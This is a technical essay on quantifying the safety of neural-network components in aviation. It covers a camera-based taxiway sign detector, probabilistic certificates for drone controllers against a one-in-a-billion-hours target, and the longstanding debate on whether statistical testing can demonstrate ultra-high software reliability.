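Aviation engineers have traditionally set numerical failure targets only for hardware, while for software they specify how carefully it must be developed. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, expects regulators to require both kinds of requirement to be met for neural networks, and works out what an hourly failure target would mean for one such network.

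The example is an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft, which Pai adapts from Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. A camera films the ground ahead, a neural network checks the images for "No Entry" signs, and the system warns the crew if it finds one. The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6. The pilot is supposed to see the sign anyway, so a missing or false warning counts as minor, with an objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

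| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Objective for the failure condition | given | 0.001 per flight hour |
| Per flight of 4 hours | 0.001 × 4 | 0.004 per flight |
| Share for missed signs | one tenth | 0.0004 per flight |
| Per sign, with 2 signs per flight | 0.0004 / 2 | 0.0002 per sign |
| Per image, if 7 or more misses out of 12 lose the sign | binomial formula | 0.124 per image |

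Pai doesn't show how 0.001 per hour leads to 0.0004 per flight, but 0.0004 is exactly a tenth of the whole flight's budget. Pai also labels the 0.0002 "per flight", although dividing by two signs makes it a probability per sign.

For the last step, let q be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If the images are independent, the probability of losing the sign is

Σ C(12, k) q^k (1 − q)^(12 − k), with k running from 7 to 12,

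where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The sum equals 0.0002 at q ≈ 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. This gives 0.00005 per sign, or 0.000025 missed signs per flight hour, a quarter of the share allotted to them.

Pai's limits for thresholds of 7 and 5 detections match the formula less closely. Pai gives about 0.087 and 0.177, while the formula gives about 0.083 and 0.172. Pai reports that Dmitriev and colleagues used a Poisson distribution and got 0.19 for a threshold of 5. At 0.19, the binomial formula gives 0.0004 per sign, twice the target.

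Because the braking system operates only while the aircraft taxies, the FAA's rule for large airplanes would set the objective at 0.001 per flight instead of 0.004. The same one-tenth share would then leave 0.00005 per sign, which would just use up Pai's margin. In practice, the FAA requires no numerical analysis for minor conditions.

Several assumptions of independence enter this chain, and some matter far more than others.

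Multiplying by an average of two signs per flight doesn't require misses of different signs to be independent, but it assumes that signs are no more likely to be missed on flights with many signs. If large airports had both more signs and more confusing backgrounds, using the average would understate the risk.

Independence between the 12 images matters most. At 30 knots, an aircraft covers about 66 metres while the pilot takes 3 seconds to react and then brakes. That leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for all 12 images, out of the 85 metres from which the network must detect the sign. Glare or dirt on the lens would therefore affect most of them. If all 12 always succeeded or failed together, the system would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target.

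A much weaker dependence is enough to violate the requirement. Suppose the network misses the sign in half the images in 1% of encounters, and in slightly under 10% of the images in the rest, so the average is still 10%. The system then loses about 0.4% of signs, nearly 20 times the target.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but says the binomial model only sets the requirement, which engineers must then verify on realistic, correlated data. This is reasonable if they test whole encounters, but not if they test only the average miss rate per image. Pai calculates that 26,393 independent images are enough to estimate that average to within 0.012, but such a test could not distinguish the harmless case from the one that loses 20 times too many signs. To show a loss rate of at most 0.0002 per sign directly with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 15,000 independent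 encounters without a loss.

The miss rate must also stay constant in service. Pai notes that it may change if the inputs drift from those the developers used, and that the failure probability is valid only while the input distribution stays the same. The analysis also assumes a working camera, uncorrupted images and no other objects that resemble the sign. Any time when one of these assumptions fails is outside the certified conditions and needs its own term.

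The least visible assumption is that the pilot, who is the main protection against entering a forbidden area, usually sees the signs that the network misses. The label "minor" depends on this assumption, but fog can hide a sign from both the camera and the pilot at once.

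## What must a certificate show to meet one failure in a billion hours?

One failure in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour, is the FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure condition and the lowest rate that can be claimed under IEC 61508. A billion hours is about 114,000 years. The running example misses this target under every pattern of use, by a factor of between about a thousand and several billion, depending on how often the drone carries out the certified manoeuvre.

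### One certificate, three hourly figures

| Pattern of use | Calculation | Expected failures per hour, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Windows back to back, with resets | 0.01 × 360 | 3.6 |
| One 10-second manoeuvre per flight | 0.01 per flight ÷ 1 hour | 0.01 |
| One demand a year | 0.01 ÷ 8,760 hours | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of about three million, although the drone, the controller and the proof are the same.

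The figure of 3.6 is valid only if every window starts inside X0, the disturbances follow the model regardless of what happened in earlier windows, and somebody restores the drone after each failure.

If the drone performs the manoeuvre once per flight, it needs to start in X0 only once, but no other part of the flight may expose it to the same danger. The division by one hour follows the FAA's rule for risks in a single phase of flight, so the 0.01 is really a probability per flight.

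The figure for the yearly demand requires a known demand rate. If demands come once a month instead, the figure is 12 times too low. It also leaves out unavailability, such as a motor that seized unnoticed between demands.

### Working backwards from the target

Dividing 10⁻⁹ by the number of windows that count towards each hour gives the largest p that meets the target:

| Pattern of use | Largest permitted p | Improvement needed on 0.01 |
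|---|---|---|
| Windows back to back | 2.8 × 10⁻¹² | 3.6 billion times |
| One manoeuvre per flight | 10⁻⁹ | 10 million times |
| One demand a year | 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,100 times |

The yearly demand is by far the easiest case, but it would still require extraordinarily reliable hardware. With one test a year, keeping the hardware's average unavailability at 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ requires fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁹ hidden faults per hour, and faults at that rate would use up the whole budget. The required p is also slightly below 10⁻⁵, the lowest probability per demand that IEC 61508 allows a system to claim.

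Researchers can already prove a small enough p for the yearly case, at least for simple models. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops et al., 2024) proves reach-avoid probabilities of 0.999999 for trained neural controllers, so p is 10⁻⁶. At one demand a year, this gives 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ failures per hour, nearly nine times lower than the target. The same p gives a rate 1,000 times too high for one manoeuvre per flight and 360,000 times too high for 360 runs an hour.

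The certified probability reached 0.999999 on all four problems with two state variables, in under three minutes on average, and on one of the two problems with three. With four state variables, compared with about a dozen for a drone, it reached 0.9999, but in only five of ten attempts.

Badings and colleagues use certificates that must be at most 1 on the initial set and at least 1/p on the unsafe set, where p is the allowed probability of failure. The lower bound on the unsafe set is therefore a million for p = 10⁻⁶ and 360 billion for p = 2.8 × 10⁻¹². Such steep functions are hard to check, because the verifier evaluates them on a grid of states and must allow for how much they could change between grid points. They therefore train the logarithm of the certificate, which has to reach only 13.8 for the larger p and 26.6 for the smaller. In a worked example with a required probability of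 0.9999, this permits a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension. For a pendulum, the whole procedure took 77 seconds at a required probability of 0.8 and 137 seconds at 0.999999. The height of the certificate is therefore probably not what prevents verification at a much smaller p.

### Fewer resets, lower rate

Sometimes an engineer can lower the hourly figure without a new proof, by resetting the drone less often. If windows of N steps start on a fixed schedule, each inside X0, the linear bound on one window gives a failure frequency of at most

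(γ + cN)/(NΔt) = γ/(NΔt) + c/Δt.

As with a single long mission, only the first term shrinks as the window grows. For the step-heavy certificate (γ = 0.002, c = 0.00008) and the start-heavy one (γ = 0.0099, c = 0.000001), the failures per hour are at most:

| Window | Step-heavy | Start-heavy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps (10 seconds) | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 steps (100 seconds) | 2.95 | 0.39 |
| Limit for long windows | 2.88 | 0.036 |

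Making the window ten times longer helps the start-heavy certificate a great deal and the step-heavy one hardly at all.

To meet a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour with 0.1-second steps, c must be below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴, regardless of the window's length. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, do the same kind of conversion for software that processes ten inputs a second. They allow a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, or 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The pendulum that Steinhardt and Tedrake certified for an hour has a c of nearly 3 × 10⁻⁹ per 0.01-second step, which gives about 0.001 failures per hour in the limit, a million times the target.

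The starting term, γ, also counts toward the target. If c accounts for half the target, a one-hour window leaves 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for γ. With c = 0 and γ = 10⁻⁶, the drone could start only once every 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, to meet the target.

### Rounding errors larger than the risk

Computers search for certificates with limited precision. An error of e in the fourth condition has the same effect as raising c by e. Solvers for polynomial certificates commonly stop once their errors are around 10⁻⁸. An error of that size at every step amounts to 0.00036 failures per hour, which is 360,000 times the target.

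Even a perfect solver would have little margin for rounding error. In double precision, the usual format for scientific computing, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so a c of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ spans only about 125 of these gaps. Evaluating a neural network takes thousands of operations, and almost every one rounds its result.

These errors can produce false certificates. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) shows one that a solver returned as valid although it did not satisfy the conditions. The error tends to grow with the degree of the polynomial, but higher degrees also usually give tighter bounds.

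One remedy is to check the finished certificate with exact algebra, as *Barrier Certificates Revisited* recommends. The check can take much longer than the search for the certificate. In work cited by *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, the search took about two minutes, but the solver z3 did not finish checking the results within its six-hour time limit. Another option is to bound the rounding error. *Certified Roundoff Error Bounds Using Semidefinite Programming* (Magron, Constantinides and Donaldson, 2015) does this for programs that evaluate nonlinear formulas, and the proof assistant Coq can check the resulting bounds for polynomial programs.

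It also helps to leave a margin, as the certificates of Badings and colleagues do by requiring the logarithm of the expected score to end up below its present value by some fixed amount. An error of 10⁻⁸ in the logarithm changes the score by one part in a hundred million, which is harmless if the margin is larger than that. Proving a p of 10⁻¹² therefore doesn't require arithmetic accurate to 10⁻¹², provided the system is safe enough to leave a margin at every step. Numerical error is a serious risk for anyone who takes a tiny p directly from a solver's output, but engineers know how to deal with it.

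### Seven standard deviations

The disturbance model is a harder problem. A normally distributed disturbance falls more than seven standard deviations from its mean with probability 2.6 × 10⁻¹², which is close to the p allowed with back-to-back windows. On average, it takes about 390 billion independent readings to observe one such disturbance. A wind sensor that takes ten readings a second would take more than 1,200 years to collect that many, and readings a tenth of a second apart are far from independent.

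Data from the middle of the distribution provide very little information about the tail. Suppose one reading in a million comes from rougher air with three times the usual standard deviation. A full day of readings would contain fewer than one of these on average, and they would hardly change the overall standard deviation. Yet the probability of exceeding seven standard deviations would be 2 × 10⁻⁸, about 7,700 times higher than under the normal distribution. Daniels and Tudor (2022) give a similar warning in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, using stock market crashes as their example of events whose probability a normal model greatly underestimates.

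The 0.999999 certificates don't test how the method handles rare disturbances, because Badings and colleagues use noise that never exceeds a fixed limit. In their linear test problem, the noise adds at most 0.01 to the position in each step, and the unsafe set is 1.15 away from the nearest starting position. To drive the system there, the noise would have to push the same way for dozens of steps while the controller did nothing. A controller that steers inwards can probably make the true risk in this model zero. The result is still good evidence that the method can prove very small bounds on risk. Periods with wind above the assumed limit fall outside the certified conditions, and the certificate can't be used to estimate the risk during them.

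Monitoring in operation can reveal that a model is wrong if the error is large enough. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, use a betting monitor, as Cao and colleagues do. In the 2026 paper's worked example, a robot climbing a hill slips backwards with probability 0.25 at each step in the model, but the real probability is higher on the steepest part. If it is 0.35 there, and the monitor may raise a false alarm with probability at most 1%, the best fixed bet needs roughly 190 steps on that stretch to detect the error. If it is 0.251, the same monitor needs about 1.7 million. The number of steps grows with the inverse square of the error, and a gust that has never occurred does not affect the monitor's winnings.

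### A billion hours of testing

Testing the real drone would avoid the need for a disturbance model, but it takes far too long. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a system with a constant but unknown failure rate that has run for t₀ hours without failing. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability that it survives another t hours is

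t₀/(t₀ + t).

With t = t₀ this is one half, so a billion hours without failure justify only an even bet on the next billion.

The required testing depends on the pattern of use just as p does. To show with 95% confidence that a failure probability is at most p, one needs about 3/p independent windows without a failure:

| Pattern of use | Failure-free windows | Time at 10 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
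| Windows back to back | 1.1 trillion | 342,000 years |
| One manoeuvre per flight | 3 billion | 950 years |
| One demand a year | 342,000 | 40 days |

The three billion hours in the top row is also the figure an annex to IEC 61508 gives for level 4 at the same confidence. Running more copies at once shortens the wait, but Butler and Finelli calculate that testing for their ten-hour mission would still take 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also identify the exception in the bottom row, where testing becomes practical because inputs are rare and each test is quick. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the 114 years fall to 16 days on a single copy.

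Redundancy could meet the requirement if the controllers' failures were independent. Two controllers with a certified p of 10⁻⁶ each would then both fail in the same window with probability 10⁻¹², which would satisfy even the back-to-back requirement. In Butler and Finelli's example, three programs vote once a second and each is wrong once in a million times. The system fails about 10⁻⁸ times per hour if the errors are independent, but without independence the probability of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 0.01. Testing whether the errors are independent enough requires measuring the rate of joint failures, which takes as long as testing the whole system. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than they would be if failures were independent. Two certified controllers in the same drone experience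 the same gusts, share an airframe, and often have proofs based on the same model.

### Replies to the argument

Nobody in this debate disputes the arithmetic. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the limit on what anyone can show depends on the system and the available evidence. They reject the idea that they had set a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴ per demand. Cheap computers now make very long simulated tests feasible, but other doubts then dominate, such as whether the software that runs the tests and judges the results is correct. A drone simulator also needs a model of the wind, so a trillion simulated windows may all rely on the same assumption as the certificate.

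Daniels and Tudor reject statistical evaluation of software much more broadly. They argue that the probability of success is rarely the same on every run, and give the example of a program that fails when a 16-bit counter overflows. If the counter went up by one at every 0.1-second step, it would overflow after about 1 hour and 49 minutes. The program would then fail on every two-hour flight, however many one-hour test flights had succeeded.

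Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that examples like this do not meet the conditions for a series of independent trials with constant probability. That seems right as a defence of the mathematics, but the engineer still has to find out whether a real controller meets those conditions. A certificate has the same weakness if its state leaves out the counter.

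The two sides agree that no statistical test can show 10⁻⁹ per hour before a system enters service, but they differ about what to rely on instead. Daniels and Tudor point to nearly 30 years of good experience with aircraft software developed under the industry's standard, DO-178. In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (2022), Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is also a statistical argument, and that it is incomplete without evidence that most of these systems achieved 10⁻⁹ and that the standard was the reason. According to a post on a system-safety mailing list, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, hundreds of millions of flight hours support a figure of about 10⁻⁸ per hour for the critical computers of aircraft like the Airbus A320. That record is impressive, but it was available only after the aircraft had flown those hours.

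Littlewood and Strigini also object that Daniels and Tudor would discard statistical testing even for modest goals, where it works. The software-based primary protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor was allowed a failure probability of up to 10⁻³ per demand because other systems backed it up. Statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that it met this goal. A drone with one demand a year is closer to this case than to an airliner's flight controls.

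A certificate could in principle supply the confidence that testing can't. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only a partial belief, such as being 80% confident that the failure rate is below 10⁻³. The method then uses the most pessimistic prior distribution consistent with that belief. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that, with fairly high prior confidence, this method could reduce the testing needed for autonomous vehicles to a feasible amount.

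For one manoeuvre per flight, suppose an engineer is 90% confident that the certificate is correct and its model fits the real drone, in which case the risk is negligible. The most pessimistic assumption for the other 10% is a failure probability just above 10⁻⁹. After n manoeuvres without failure, the engineer's confidence that the drone meets the target is

0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 · e^(−n/10⁹)).

This reaches 95% confidence after about 750 million manoeuvres, or 237 years of testing instead of 950. Starting from 94% confidence cuts the testing to 61 years, and starting from 95% requires none. Nearly all of the final confidence therefore comes from trust in the proof and its model, since any test flights a manufacturer could afford would add very little.

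It is hard to say how much to trust a proof. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that a proof can contain errors, and that finding one would not show whether the true failure rate is high or low. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false; without such figures, the 90% is a guess.
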